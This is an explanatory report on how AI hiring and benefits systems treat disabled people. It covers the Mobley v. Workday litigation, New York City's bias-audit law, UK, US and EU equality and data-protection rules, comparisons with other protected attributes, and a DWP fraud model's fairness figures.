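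The proxies for disability also differ from one disabled person to the next. Mobley's claim began with personality tests, while Hughes's depends on employment gaps and leave. Leila, the imaginary applicant who was born deaf, might have an unbroken work history.

### Bias tests and applicant data

Workday has tested Candidate Skills Match for bias, and the plaintiffs asked for the data, code and results. In May 2026, magistrate judge Laurel Beeler denied the request. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that she ruled that attorney-client privilege protected the tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice.

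The plaintiffs had argued that privilege protects communications, not facts, and that Workday had given up the privilege by publicising the tests in an "AI Fact Sheet". Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, written by lawyers who defend employers, explains that the second argument failed because Workday had not used the tests in court to argue that its tools are unbiased. If Workday did so later, it could lose the privilege. Lin upheld the decision in June, so the plaintiffs cannot get the tests for any characteristic.

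Beeler also declined to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. Under Workday's standard contract, the customers own the data (CDF Labor Law, 2026). The plaintiffs could ask the employers directly, but some that received subpoenas replied that Workday should supply it.

The plaintiffs' lawyers caused part of the delay. In January 2026, Lin noted in the *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that they had sent no subpoenas to other companies, although they had received Workday's customer list three months earlier. If the evidence on disability has gaps, the nature of disability is therefore not the only cause.

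The plaintiffs did win access to some of Workday's own records. Workday uses the same AI tools to hire its own staff, so Beeler ordered it to produce its EEO-1 reports and its documents for the Labor Department office that oversees federal contractors. The EEO-1 reports contain nothing on age or disability. The contractor documents might include disability figures, since contractors had to collect answers to Form CC-305. But these figures would cover only Workday's own applicants and employees who chose to disclose a disability.

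### The dispute over certification

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. Unlike a collective action, a class action of this kind can include people who never signed up. The original complaint proposed a class of applicants who were African American, over 40 "and/or" disabled, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Coverage of the new motion lists a disability class but does not define it.

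The class definition determines who has to prove what. If the class covered only people who disclosed a disability on an employer's form, its members would be relatively easy to identify, but it would omit everyone with a disability who did not disclose one. If it covered everyone with a qualifying disability, the court might have to examine individual medical histories.

On November 10 Workday opposed the motion and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that two different companies built the three features and trained them on different data, that each customer decides whether to switch them on, and that recruiters make the decisions. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. Except for the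 last, which concerns the age collective, these objections apply to every characteristic.

Workday also argues that applicants met the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature as from the nearly 500 that had not. The comparison is weak evidence of the software's effect because it relies on the plaintiffs' own declarations, and people who join a lawsuit over rejections will mostly have been rejected everywhere. A better test would compare disabled and non-disabled applicants' success rates at the same employer before and after it enabled a feature, but an expert would need to know who was disabled.

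According to Workday, the data the plaintiffs obtained also contained no age data, so their expert did not analyse age. Workday says the expert also declined to give an opinion on what caused any disparity. Bot Mutiny does not report what the expert could analyse for race or sex, or whether there was any disability data.

The gap is easier to fill for age. In the 2025 certification order, Lin cited a case against Google in which the court told the parties to use graduation dates to identify which applicants to notify. An expert could use the same dates to estimate a disparity by age, if the employers supplied them. The nearest equivalents for disability are employment gaps and medical leave, but the plaintiffs say the software penalises these. Using them to infer who is disabled would therefore be circular, as it is to infer disability from slow answers on a test. In the example of 1,000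 applicants, 82% of the labels would also be wrong.

Disability also makes it harder to find a question that all members of the class share. Lin reasoned that the members' age claims "rise and fall together". But Mobley and Hughes offer different explanations of how software disadvantages them, and evidence for one might not support the other. Workday's brief lists three features as under challenge, and personality tests are not among them. If the case narrows to those features, Mobley may need another explanation of how they disadvantage people with depression.

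The plaintiffs could answer that the same tools rated every applicant in the proposed class and that the total effect on disabled applicants is a common question. They could also propose a narrower class, such as applicants whose CVs show medical leave. Any bias against its members would work through the same mechanism, but Mobley might not belong to that class. Lin will hear the request for class certification and Workday's request to break up the age collective on March 9, 2027.

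## Audit, equality and data-protection rules: how the law treats disability differently

The plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* are still trying to obtain data on how hiring software treats different groups. The New York City Council tried to make employers publish such data without a lawsuit. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from screening candidates with certain automated tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The law was the first of its kind, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023.

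### Which groups a New York audit must cover

The auditor has to test a tool's effect by race, ethnicity and sex, the categories used in EEO-1 reports. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculations. The auditor divides each category's selection rate by that of the most selected category. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the shares of people who score above the median. The calculations also cover combinations such as Hispanic women, but not disability or age. Under the law, an audit "shall include but not be limited to" the EEO-1 categories, so an auditor could add disability, but no employer has to ask for it.

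The notice gives no reason for leaving disability out. It describes the calculations as consistent with the EEOC's Uniform Guidelines, which also exclude disability. An early draft of the law would have required auditors to check whether a tool complied with all the employment discrimination laws that applied in the city, including those on disability. Alexandra Givens, head of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Fortune (2021) that the council had weakened the bill and left out disability and age bias, which is harder to detect. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, cite research that attributes the narrow scope partly to industry lobbying.

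A member of the public gave the closest thing to a practical reason, arguing in a comment to the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection that disability, sexual orientation and religion are hard to estimate from limited information and that people may not feel comfortable sharing them. NYCLU (2023), the New York branch of the ACLU, objected that the examples in the proposed rule left out age and disability.

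Disability organisations had doubts about the statistics too. In the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Amendments to Int. No. 1894* (2021), 20 organisations urged the council to keep disability in the law but warned that statistical audits could not capture the range of disabilities or how differently people experience the same one. They wanted vendors to explain how they had designed their tools to avoid bias that an audit would miss. They also wanted applicants to know in advance what a tool measured and to be able to switch to another test without penalty.

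The rule keeps a little of this. Employers must tell candidates which characteristics the tool assesses, at least ten business days before using it, and explain how to request an alternative process or a reasonable accommodation. But the rule does not require employers to offer an alternative, so disabled candidates have to rely on other laws to get one.

Adding disability to the list would not be enough to make the audits informative. An auditor may leave a category out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, and the five screen-reader and magnifier users among Trewin's 1,000 applicants make up 0.5%. Even when a small group is included, one selection can change its ratio considerably. In the notice's own example, a hypothetical tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90.

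The city also forbids auditors to use inferred demographic data, according to the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). This protects applicants from guesses about their health, but a disability audit would then depend on applicants choosing to disclose their disabilities.

### What reviewers of the audits found

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to candidates. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool replaces human judgement or weighs heavily in the decision. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs does, so two companies could use the same software and only one would need an audit.

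Gerchick and colleagues collected all the audits they could find up to November 2024, 116 in total. Almost none went beyond the required categories. In 83% of them, race or sex was missing for some applicants. To show how much this could matter, the researchers calculated the lowest and highest selection rates that were possible for each group:

$$\frac{s}{n+x}\leq \text{selection rate}\leq\frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

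Here n is the number of applicants known to belong to the group, s is the number of those the tool selected, and x is the number of applicants whose group is unknown. With these limits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That assumes everyone with missing data belonged to the same group, which is unlikely. If the applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure was 28%.

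Missing answers would probably be a bigger problem for disability than for age, gender or race. Suppose 60 of 1,000 applicants say they are disabled, 600 say they are not and 340 do not answer. The employer selects 10% of each group that answered. The selection rate for all disabled applicants could then be anywhere from 1.5% to 86.5%, depending on how many of the 340 are disabled and how many of those were selected. Even if only 60 of the 340 are disabled, and the employer selected between none and 12 of them, the disabled applicants' selection rate could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 times the rate for applicants who said they were not disabled.

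Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws cover disability, pregnancy and age. They also found that some auditors used invented applicants in ways that revealed nothing about the tool. One auditor assigned scores with a random number generator. A law that allowed audits to use invented applicants with disabilities would need to set standards for making them realistic.

The city did little to enforce the law. The New York State Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective" in an audit published in December 2025, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. The responsible department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff made test calls to the city's complaints line, 75% never reached the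 department. The department has agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

The law requires employers to publish audit results, but not to stop using a tool whose results are bad. In Illinois, by contrast, the state's human rights act has expressly prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment since January 2026 and required employers to tell people when they use it, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). That act covers disability and does not depend on an annual calculation. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated tools affect employees.

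### Adjustments and favourable treatment in UK law

Britain's Equality Act 2010 forbids direct discrimination, which means treating someone less favourably because of a protected attribute, and indirect discrimination, the British counterpart of disparate impact. Comparing selection rates can help to prove indirect discrimination, but an organisation can defend the practice by showing that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

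For disability, the Act adds a duty to make reasonable adjustments. If a practice puts a disabled person at a substantial disadvantage compared with people who are not disabled, the organisation must take reasonable steps to remove the disadvantage. Binns and Kirkham stress that this duty is more demanding than it sounds. Courts decide what is reasonable and have required expensive changes. A step can be reasonable even if it has only some prospect of working. The disabled person must show the disadvantage, and the organisation must then find a remedy.

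In *Archibald v Fife Council* (2004), for example, a road sweeper had become almost unable to walk after an operation. She applied for more than 100 other jobs at the council but was not selected after competitive interviews. The House of Lords ruled that the council's duty could include moving her into a suitable job without a competitive interview. An employer that treated her like every other candidate might therefore have broken the law.

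The duty to make adjustments begins earlier for service providers than for employers. A service provider has to plan ahead for disabled customers, but an employer has to act only if it knows, or could reasonably be expected to know, that a particular person is disabled and at a disadvantage. A bank that answers its telephone line with speech recognition should therefore already have considered callers with dysarthria. An employer that uses the same software for interviews may have no duty to adjust it until it has reason to know that an applicant has a speech impairment.

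The Act also lets organisations treat disabled people more favourably than non-disabled people. An employer could offer an interview to every disabled applicant who meets the minimum requirements for a job, and a non-disabled applicant could not claim direct discrimination. Protection against sex and race discrimination is symmetrical, apart from narrow exceptions for positive action, so a man could usually claim direct discrimination if the employer made the same offer only to women.

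UK law also forbids "discrimination arising from disability", which means treating a disabled person unfavourably, without a good enough justification, because of something that results from their disability. If an employer's model gives Joan a low score because she missed a year of work through illness, she does not have to find a comparable applicant or show that the model disadvantages disabled people in general. The gap only needs to have had more than a trivial influence on her rejection. A mother who missed a year of work to look after her children would normally have to show that the model put women as a group at a disadvantage.

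Joan's claim would fail, however, if the employer did not know about her disability and could not reasonably have been expected to know. She would not have to show that the employer knew her illness had caused the gap. Applicants who do not disclose a disability therefore lose some of their legal protection, although they can still claim indirect discrimination.

Binns and Kirkham call enforcement the main weakness of these laws. Disabled people usually have to bring a case themselves, legal help is scarce, and in claims against service providers they risk having to pay the other side's costs.

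### US rules on accommodation, tests and questions

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for a qualified person's known limitations, unless this would cause undue hardship. Since 2008 it has expressly ruled out claims of discrimination for not being disabled. By contrast, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act protects everyone equally from race and sex discrimination, and in 2025 the Supreme Court confirmed that members of majority groups do not have to meet a higher standard of proof.

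Title VII also forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, but this ban does not cover disability. An employer that added marks to women's scores to correct a known bias in a test would probably break the law, whereas using a different scoring method for a blind applicant could be an accommodation.

Under the ADA, an employer also may not use selection criteria that "screen out or tend to screen out" a disabled individual or a class of disabled people, unless the criteria are job-related and consistent with business necessity. It must choose and run tests so that the results reflect the skills it wants to measure rather than an applicant's impaired sensory, manual or speaking skills, unless the test is meant to measure those skills.

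People keep this protection even if they adapt to their impairments. Under the ADA, courts must ignore most of the benefit a person gets from hearing aids, medication, assistive technology or learned behaviour when deciding whether the person is disabled. Martin could therefore count as disabled even if he hears fairly well with a hearing aid, and Petr's private methods for reading long documents would not weaken his claim to be disabled.

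The ADA's ban on asking applicants about disability has limits. Before making a job offer, an employer may ask whether an applicant can do particular tasks. It may also describe the hiring process and ask whether the applicant needs an accommodation for it. After making an offer, it may ask medical questions if it asks everyone entering the same kind of job, but by then a screening tool has already filtered the applicants.

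UK law also restricts health questions before a job offer, but explicitly allows them for monitoring the diversity of applicants. A British employer can therefore collect disability labels for an audit at a stage when an American employer runs a legal risk by asking.

In May 2022 the EEOC published guidance on how the ADA applies to hiring software. The agency warned employers not to rely on a vendor's assurance that a tool was free of bias, since the vendor might have tested only for race and sex. It removed the guidance from its website in January 2025, after President Trump took office. The ADA itself did not change, so employers still have the same duties.

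### When equal selection rates are no defence

Nadia scored 79 on the test with marks for speed because her screen reader slowed her down. Suppose the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 80. The tool passes 10 of 50 disabled applicants and 190 of 950 others. Both rates are 20%, so the selection-rate ratio is 1, but Nadia does not get an interview.

In the United States, the blind applicant could argue that the speed marks measured her use of a screen reader instead of her knowledge. In Britain, she could claim a failure to make reasonable adjustments if the employer knew, or should have known, that she was at a disadvantage. Neither argument depends on how the other 49 disabled applicants did. Most of them may not use a screen reader, and a deaf applicant's success is no evidence that the test was fair to a blind one. The EEOC also noted, in guidance it has since withdrawn, that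 a person can lose a job opportunity because of a disability however well other disabled people perform.

Nadia could still lose if the employer showed that the job requires quick answers, as handling emergency calls might, and that no reasonable accommodation would let her work fast enough. A tool that fails the comparison can also be lawful if the employer can justify the test and has made the adjustments people needed.

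Balanced results are not a complete defence against a race claim either. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), an employer had promoted Black candidates at a higher rate than white ones overall, but the Supreme Court still allowed Black employees to challenge a written test that had ruled them out earlier. But their claim depended on Black candidates' lower pass rate on that test, whereas Nadia could bring hers even if she were the only blind person who had ever applied.

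### When organisations may use disability data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it treat disability as health data. Health data is one of the "special categories", which organisations may use only if they meet an extra condition. Race, religion and sexual orientation are also special categories, but sex and age are not. The restriction can also apply to inferences, so an employer that used slow answers to work out who was disabled could be processing health data even if it never asked about disability.

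One possible condition is the person's explicit consent. But consent must be freely given, and Binns and Kirkham doubt that it can be when the employer asking for it has power over the person. Other conditions cover employment-law duties, research, and reasons of substantial public interest. UK law counts equal-opportunities monitoring as one of these reasons, provided the employer does not use the data to make decisions about particular people.

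Binns and Kirkham therefore argue that data-protection law allows fairness testing. A British company could record which volunteers have speech impairments, compare the errors its interview software makes for them with those it makes for other people, and change the model. Because the law allows this, it is also harder for an employer to justify not testing by saying the data is too sensitive.

The GDPR also gives rights to people who do not want to bring a discrimination case. Nadia could ask for a copy of the data the employer held about her, including the log of her response times, and add a statement explaining why they were long. If software alone had rejected her, she could ask for a person to reconsider the decision. Using these rights costs much less than a lawsuit, but she would still need to know that something went wrong.

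The EU's AI Act of 2024 allowed providers of high-risk systems, which include recruitment tools, to use special category data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider first had to establish that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be good enough. It then had to restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it after correcting the bias. Amendments in 2026 extended the permission to organisations that use AI systems and to systems outside the high-risk category, but kept the strict necessity test. They also postponed the high-risk rules for recruitment tools from August 2026 to December 2027.

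This permission removes a legal obstacle but does not give anyone a reason to disclose a disability. The duty to delete the data may also cause problems in the case of disability, because the ways people adapt change over time. A provider that corrected its model for one generation of screen readers might have to recruit volunteers again for the next. The Act also requires providers to make high-risk systems comply with EU accessibility standards, which they can do without collecting personal data.

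### Disability as an input to a model

The law distinguishes between using disability labels while building a model and using them when the model makes a decision. Suppose interview software scores people who stammer 12 points too low on average. The developer could retrain the model on recordings from volunteers who stammer, and applicants would not have to disclose anything. Or the employer could ask every applicant whether they stammer and have the system add 12 points to the scores of those who say yes. Computer scientists call the second approach treatment disparity. Binns and Kirkham say it can give a better balance between accuracy and equal results across groups.

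Lawyers disagree about whether treatment disparity is lawful for protected attributes in general. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, writing about US law in 2016, worried that taking the attribute into account may itself be discrimination, even when the model is meant to prevent it. Deborah Hellman argued in 2020 that it is not always discrimination, for instance when a model uses race only to decide how much weight to give other information that predicts better for one group than for another.

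Binns and Kirkham think the objection is much weaker for disability. UK law permits more favourable treatment of disabled people, so they think raising a disabled applicant's score is lawful and expect it will sometimes be required. The ADA bars claims by non-disabled people, which supports a similar conclusion in the United States, although an employer there would have trouble collecting disability labels before making an offer.

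That argument is convincing for an adjustment that can only help. It is weaker for a model that learns how to use the label, because the model might learn to lower some disabled people's scores. The UK exemption also covers only complaints by people who are not disabled. If an employer adds points for a stammer and none for slurred speech, an applicant with slurred speech might still have a claim. A uniform 12 points, like a uniform correction for test times, would not suit everyone who needed an adjustment.

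Data law creates a further difficulty when no person is involved in the decision. The GDPR allows a fully automated decision with serious consequences to use special category data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the rules on automated decisions but kept strict conditions for those that use such data. It is doubtful whether job applicants can give valid consent, and the UK's provision on equal opportunities does not cover decisions about individuals. An employer might therefore break discrimination law if its system ignores a stammer, and data law if the system takes the stammer into account. Binns and Kirkham conclude that it could be impossible to use such a system lawfully. They see some merit in this, because it might keep harmful tools with inadequate corrections off the market, but would regret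 it if it also blocked adjustments that disabled people wanted.

An employer can avoid the conflict by having a person make the decision. If an applicant mentions a stammer, a recruiter can disregard the software's score and watch the interview. The strict limits on automated decisions then no longer apply, and the employer can rely on the GDPR condition for duties under employment law, which include making adjustments. But the recruiter has to exercise real judgement. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, and the same reasoning could apply to a recruiter who simply accepts the software's ranking.

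## Which of these difficulties race, gender, age, religion and sexual orientation share

Trewin compared disability with age, gender and race. Sexual orientation and religion are a harder test of her claim, because people can keep both private and may have strong reasons to. Race and gender also don't fit as neatly into categories as a dataset column suggests.

### What silence costs

*Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics* (Tomasev, McKee and colleagues, 2021) treats sexual orientation and gender identity as typical examples of attributes that are missing from data. Sometimes a dataset's designers didn't think to ask about them. In other cases the law forbids asking, or an honest answer could put someone in danger. Both attributes can also change over time and between social settings, so a fixed label may be wrong even if everyone answers.

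Revealing sexual orientation or religion can be more dangerous than revealing a disability. A disabled applicant who discloses may be turned down for a job, but in countries that criminalise homosexuality, a gay person whose orientation becomes known may face prison or violence. The authorities in some of these countries already use dating apps to trap people. Members of persecuted religious minorities can face similar dangers.

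Inferring sexual orientation raises the same objections as inferring disability. In 2017 Stanford researchers trained a model on 35,326 photographs of faces to predict sexual orientation. Critics found serious flaws in the method, but Tomasev and colleagues think accurate predictions from people's online behaviour are plausible in the near future. An accurate model could reveal people's orientation without their consent, just as one that infers disability from response times could reveal a medical condition.

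Unlike silence about sexual orientation, silence about a disability can affect a person's test score as well as their label. Suppose Daniel, an imaginary gay applicant, does not mention his orientation. He takes the same test as everyone else, and his score measures his knowledge as accurately as it measures anyone's. If Nadia does not mention that she is blind, she may have to take a test that works badly with her screen reader.

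Gay and transgender people can't always protect themselves by staying silent either. A transgender applicant's degree certificate may carry a former name. A gay applicant may have to leave good experience off a CV, because human graders have scored the same CVs lower when they included items associated with being queer. But these applicants rarely have to disclose anything to get a test that measures their ability properly.

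### Race and gender as unstable labels

ProPublica's comparison of Black and white defendants' COMPAS scores is probably the best-known result in fairness research. But *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2019) reports that the journalists did not know how the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, had decided each defendant's race. A person's recorded race can differ between records, even within one jurisdiction.

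Hanna and colleagues distinguish several things that a dataset might record as race. A woman might describe herself as mixed-race, tick "Black" on a form that allows one answer, look Hispanic to a stranger and believe that most people see her as white. A dataset might also record her skin colour. All of these can change, and research has found that an arrest or a change in social class affects how people report their own race. Hanna and colleagues also argue that race is a relationship between people and institutions rather than a natural property of a person. The social account of disability similarly locates the disadvantage outside the body.

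They still want researchers to measure race, but with a measure that suits the harm. The race a stranger perceives matters for discrimination in the street, while skin colour matters for a camera. The Louisville study of exam monitoring, for example, sorted students by skin tone because the software had to find their faces. An auditor can do the same for disability by recording which assistive technology people use in an online test, or how easily listeners understand them in a spoken interview.

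Gender categories can also hide differences. A record of someone's legal gender may not match their identity, and a form with two options leaves out non-binary people. Sexual orientation covers groups with different experiences, and an analysis that combined gay men and lesbian women would miss differences between them. According to research that Tomasev and colleagues cite, American laws against employment discrimination raised gay men's hourly wages by 2.7% on average but reduced lesbian women's employment by 1.7%.

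The other categories are also varied, but disability is much more so. This variety means that disabled people may need opposite things, a problem that is less common in the other categories. *Cripping AI* gives the example of a video meeting in which blind participants may want their cameras off for privacy, while deaf participants need to see people's faces. By contrast, an organisation that removed bias against one ethnic group from its hiring would rarely have to make the process worse for another.

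Change over time also affects race and disability differently. If a man starts to describe himself as mixed-race, an auditor has to move him to another group, but his test score still means the same thing. When Joan's vision blurs, her label may stay the same while her response times stop measuring what they measured a month earlier.

### Adaptation without an impairment

People without disabilities also develop habits that software misclassifies. Drag queens often exchange mock insults, which can help queer people cope with hostility. One study found that a system for detecting toxic language rated drag queens' posts about as offensive as those of white supremacists. The system did not account for why the words were used, just as exam-monitoring software does not account for why a student leans towards the screen when it flags the movement as a sign of cheating.

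Someone taking a test in a second language is an even closer parallel to Nadia. They may know the answers but need extra time to read the questions, so scoring them on speed penalises them for something the employer did not mean to measure. As with screen readers, the extra time needed varies from person to person.

This weakens the claim that adaptation is unique to disability. The contrast with race and gender remains, because most women and most members of ethnic minorities use a test in the same way as other applicants. Disabled people are much more likely to do the task differently, whether by using different equipment or by working at a different speed.

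### Who is entitled to an adjustment

Employers sometimes have to make adjustments for other groups too. In the United States, they must accommodate religious practices unless this would cause undue hardship, and since 2023 the Pregnant Workers Fairness Act has given pregnant workers a similar right to accommodation. An applicant who observes the Sabbath might need to take a test on Monday instead of Saturday, and a pregnant applicant might need extra breaks.

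These adjustments mostly change the time or conditions of a test. The employer can mark the Sabbath observer's answers as usual, whereas an accessible version of Nadia's test may not measure quite the same skill. Pregnancy is closer to disability because it can cause fatigue and nausea that vary from day to day. But it ends within months, and the adjustments it requires differ less from person to person.

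The table gives a rough comparison. The entries on privacy, variety, change and adaptation are matters of judgement.

| | Kept private | Variety | Change | Adaptation affects data | Special category in EU data law | US duty to accommodate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability | Often | Very high | Sometimes within hours | Often | Yes | Yes |
| Race | Sometimes | High | Records often disagree | Sometimes | Yes | No |
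| Gender | Mainly by transgender people | Moderate | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | No |
| Age | Rarely | Low | Predictable | Sometimes | No | No |
| Religion | Often | High | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| Sexual orientation | Often | Moderate | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes | No |
| Pregnancy | In the early months | Moderate | Within months | Sometimes | Yes, as health data | Yes |

Disability shares each difficulty in the table with at least one other attribute. Religion is the most similar overall, because it also involves privacy, variety, legal limits on data and a duty to accommodate. But religion mostly doesn't affect how a person performs the task, so a test score usually means the same for a Muslim applicant as for a Christian one.

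### How often researchers study each attribute

*Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern) examined 36 datasets that researchers use to test fairness methods. Three had a variable on disability or health, and none had one on religion, belief or opinion. Of the 233 experiments whose protected attribute could be identified, none used disability or health. Articles at two leading conferences on AI ethics and fairness mentioned race and gender about ten times as often as disability, religion, sexual orientation or socioeconomic status.

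The attention researchers give these attributes does not match their protection in law. The study compared eight sets of human-rights and anti-discrimination rules from around the world. All eight protect religion, five name disability and three name sexual orientation. If researchers had chosen attributes based on legal protection, they would have studied religion about as often as race.

The count covers only tabular data, so it leaves out work on speech and the later hiring experiments with language models. But those experiments use invented candidates and do not add disability labels to the datasets that other researchers use to test their methods.

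Researchers who study disability also focus on some groups more than others. In *Toward A Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability*, Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri (2025) reviewed 76 papers published between 2019 and 2023. Blind people and people with low vision featured in 23, more than any other group. The reviewers call for more work on people with motor, learning or cognitive disabilities.

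### Whether disability was too hard or overlooked

*Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* suggests that researchers may have put other attributes first because disability is so varied, they feared oversimplifying it, and the ethics of the data are complex. Legal limits on health data and on what employers can ask add to the difficulty, but difficulty can't fully explain why researchers put other attributes first.

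An attribute can go unstudied in fairness analysis even when the data are available. Income and property are fairly easy to put in a table, and the datasets include socioeconomic variables more often than disability. Researchers still seldom treat socioeconomic status as a protected attribute, and often use wealth as an ordinary input or as the thing to predict. The study links this partly to a belief that people deserve their wealth or poverty.

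Evidence from speech recognition supports the same conclusion. Errors are easy to count, and researchers had already shown that systems make more of them for people with speech impairments, but their work attracted little attention at fairness conferences.

No experiment used disability, but this is weaker evidence of neglect than it seems, because only three datasets contained the attribute and researchers may rarely have chosen those datasets for any purpose. Many researchers use the same few datasets so that they can compare their results with earlier ones. If those datasets leave out an attribute, a researcher who wants to study it has to collect new data and give up that comparison. An initial difficulty can therefore lead to years of neglect, even after the difficulty has eased.

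### The objection that fairness is the wrong aim

Some disability scholars doubt that better comparisons are what disabled people most need. Bennett and Keyes (2019), in *What is the Point of Fairness?*, consider software meant to diagnose autism from children's facial expressions and movements. Existing diagnoses are biased by gender and ethnicity, so software trained on them may miss autistic girls and children from ethnic minorities. A fairness analysis would reveal the gap, and the developer could then collect more varied training data.

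Bennett and Keyes argue that even diagnostic software that worked equally well for every child would strengthen psychiatrists' power to decide who counts as autistic and further reduce the weight given to autistic people's own accounts. In their view, this is a larger problem than unequal performance. They also question whether an earlier diagnosis is always better, because the label has exposed some children to harmful attempts to change their behaviour. They want researchers to ask about justice instead, including who holds power over disabled people and whether a system should exist.

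A second example is software that describes the world to blind people. A fairness analysis might find that it recognises objects in wealthy Western homes better than objects in poorer ones. Correcting this would make the software useful to more blind people, but it could also help to justify surveillance technology, and it would shift some of the user's judgement to a commercial device.

Part of their argument comes from Anna Lauren Hoffmann's criticism of fairness methods in general. These methods are designed to improve disadvantaged people's position without examining other people's advantages, require clearly defined traits, and usually cover one form of disadvantage and one decision at a time. These criticisms apply to race as well. Hanna and colleagues want researchers to study the processes that produce racial inequality, and they cite an activist who rejects imprisonment itself, not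 only biased risk scores. The criticisms therefore do not show that disability is a special case.

Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri identified 175 harms in the papers they reviewed and sorted them into 48 themes. Comparing selection rates between groups would miss some of these harms. For example, a delivery driver with endometriosis had to follow bumpy routes that made her condition worse, because the platform did not allow alternatives. A woman with a brain injury also found it "freaky" that Facebook kept suggesting groups for people with brain injuries.

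Only about 10% of the 175 harms involved losing a job, a benefit or some other opportunity or resource. The review may undercount such losses because it drew mainly on research about individual users' experiences, and a user can describe a misleading caption more easily than an unexplained job rejection.

The review identifies three harms as specific to disability, but each has a parallel elsewhere:

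- A blind person may be unable to check an automatic description of a photograph. Someone who relies on machine translation may be equally unable to check a letter in a language they can't read.
- An organisation may replace a sign-language interpreter with cheap software that works badly. It could do the same to someone who needs a Spanish interpreter.
- Software may reinforce the idea that disability is a medical defect. Psychiatrists once classified homosexuality as an illness, and many countries still require a diagnosis before transgender people can get treatment.

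*Cripping AI* goes further and rejects a fixed division between disabled and non-disabled people. Its title uses "crip", a slur that some disabled people have reclaimed, as a verb for exposing assumptions about what is normal. The paper argues that research should examine how AI creates disability, treat disabled people's experience as expertise, and recognise the work they do to make technology usable. For example, many navigation systems send blind pedestrians through the widest open space. A developer who counted collisions would judge such a route a success, but blind people often use objects along the way to work out where they are.

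This approach can also change what researchers measure. People who stutter checked the labels in a widely cited collection of stuttered speech and disagreed with more than a quarter of them. Even a precise error rate based on those labels could measure the wrong things.

The paper still supports measurement. It calls for detailed audits of speech recognition because the failures differ among people who stutter. Someone who repeats sounds may see invented words in the captions, while a voice assistant may cut off someone whose speech stops for a moment. The disagreement with fairness researchers is therefore mainly about who chooses the categories and the goal. An error rate can't show whether a system should exist, but without one, a company can deny that the system works badly for anyone.

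### What a UK benefits model's figures reveal

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to look for fraud in requests for advances, which are early payments to people who have just claimed the benefit Universal Credit. The model flags risky requests, and a member of staff decides whether to pay.

Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes an internal DWP assessment from February 2024, obtained by the Public Law Project, a legal charity, through a freedom of information request. The assessment found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality, but did not cover race, sex, religion or sexual orientation. The DWP had blacked out the details, so readers could not tell whether the model singled out disabled people more or less often. Public Law Project's *DWP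 needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* says that disabled people "were discriminated against", but the published part of the assessment does not establish this.

Race and religion are missing from the Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) for the same reason as disability, which is that too few people gave usable answers to optional questions about them. The report analyses a machine-learning model that flags requests for benefit advances, and it covers April 2024 to March 2025. Age was the only protected attribute the department measured, because it could calculate age from dates of birth. Fewer than 70% of the people whose requests the model had flagged gave a usable answer about the others.

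The department did have answers to a question in the claim itself, which asked about "any disabilities, illnesses, or ongoing conditions". Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reports that officials had used reported illness as a proxy for disability. In 2025 the department said that it could not stand in for disability, because some of the illnesses people report do not meet the legal definition. The results are still informative:

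| Group | Likelihood of a flag, relative to comparison group | Likelihood that a flag is correct, relative to comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| People who reported an illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| People aged 55 to 65 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |

The comparison groups are people who reported no illness, people aged 35 to 44 and UK nationals. A flag counts as correct if staff then refuse the payment, so a flag that led to a wrongful refusal would also count as correct.

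The model flagged people with a reported illness much less often than others, but its flags for them were much less likely to be correct. DWP called this a "good" outcome because both ratios comparing them with others were below 1. Flags for people aged 55 to 65 were about as unreliable, but DWP treated that result as a problem because the model also flagged this group more often.

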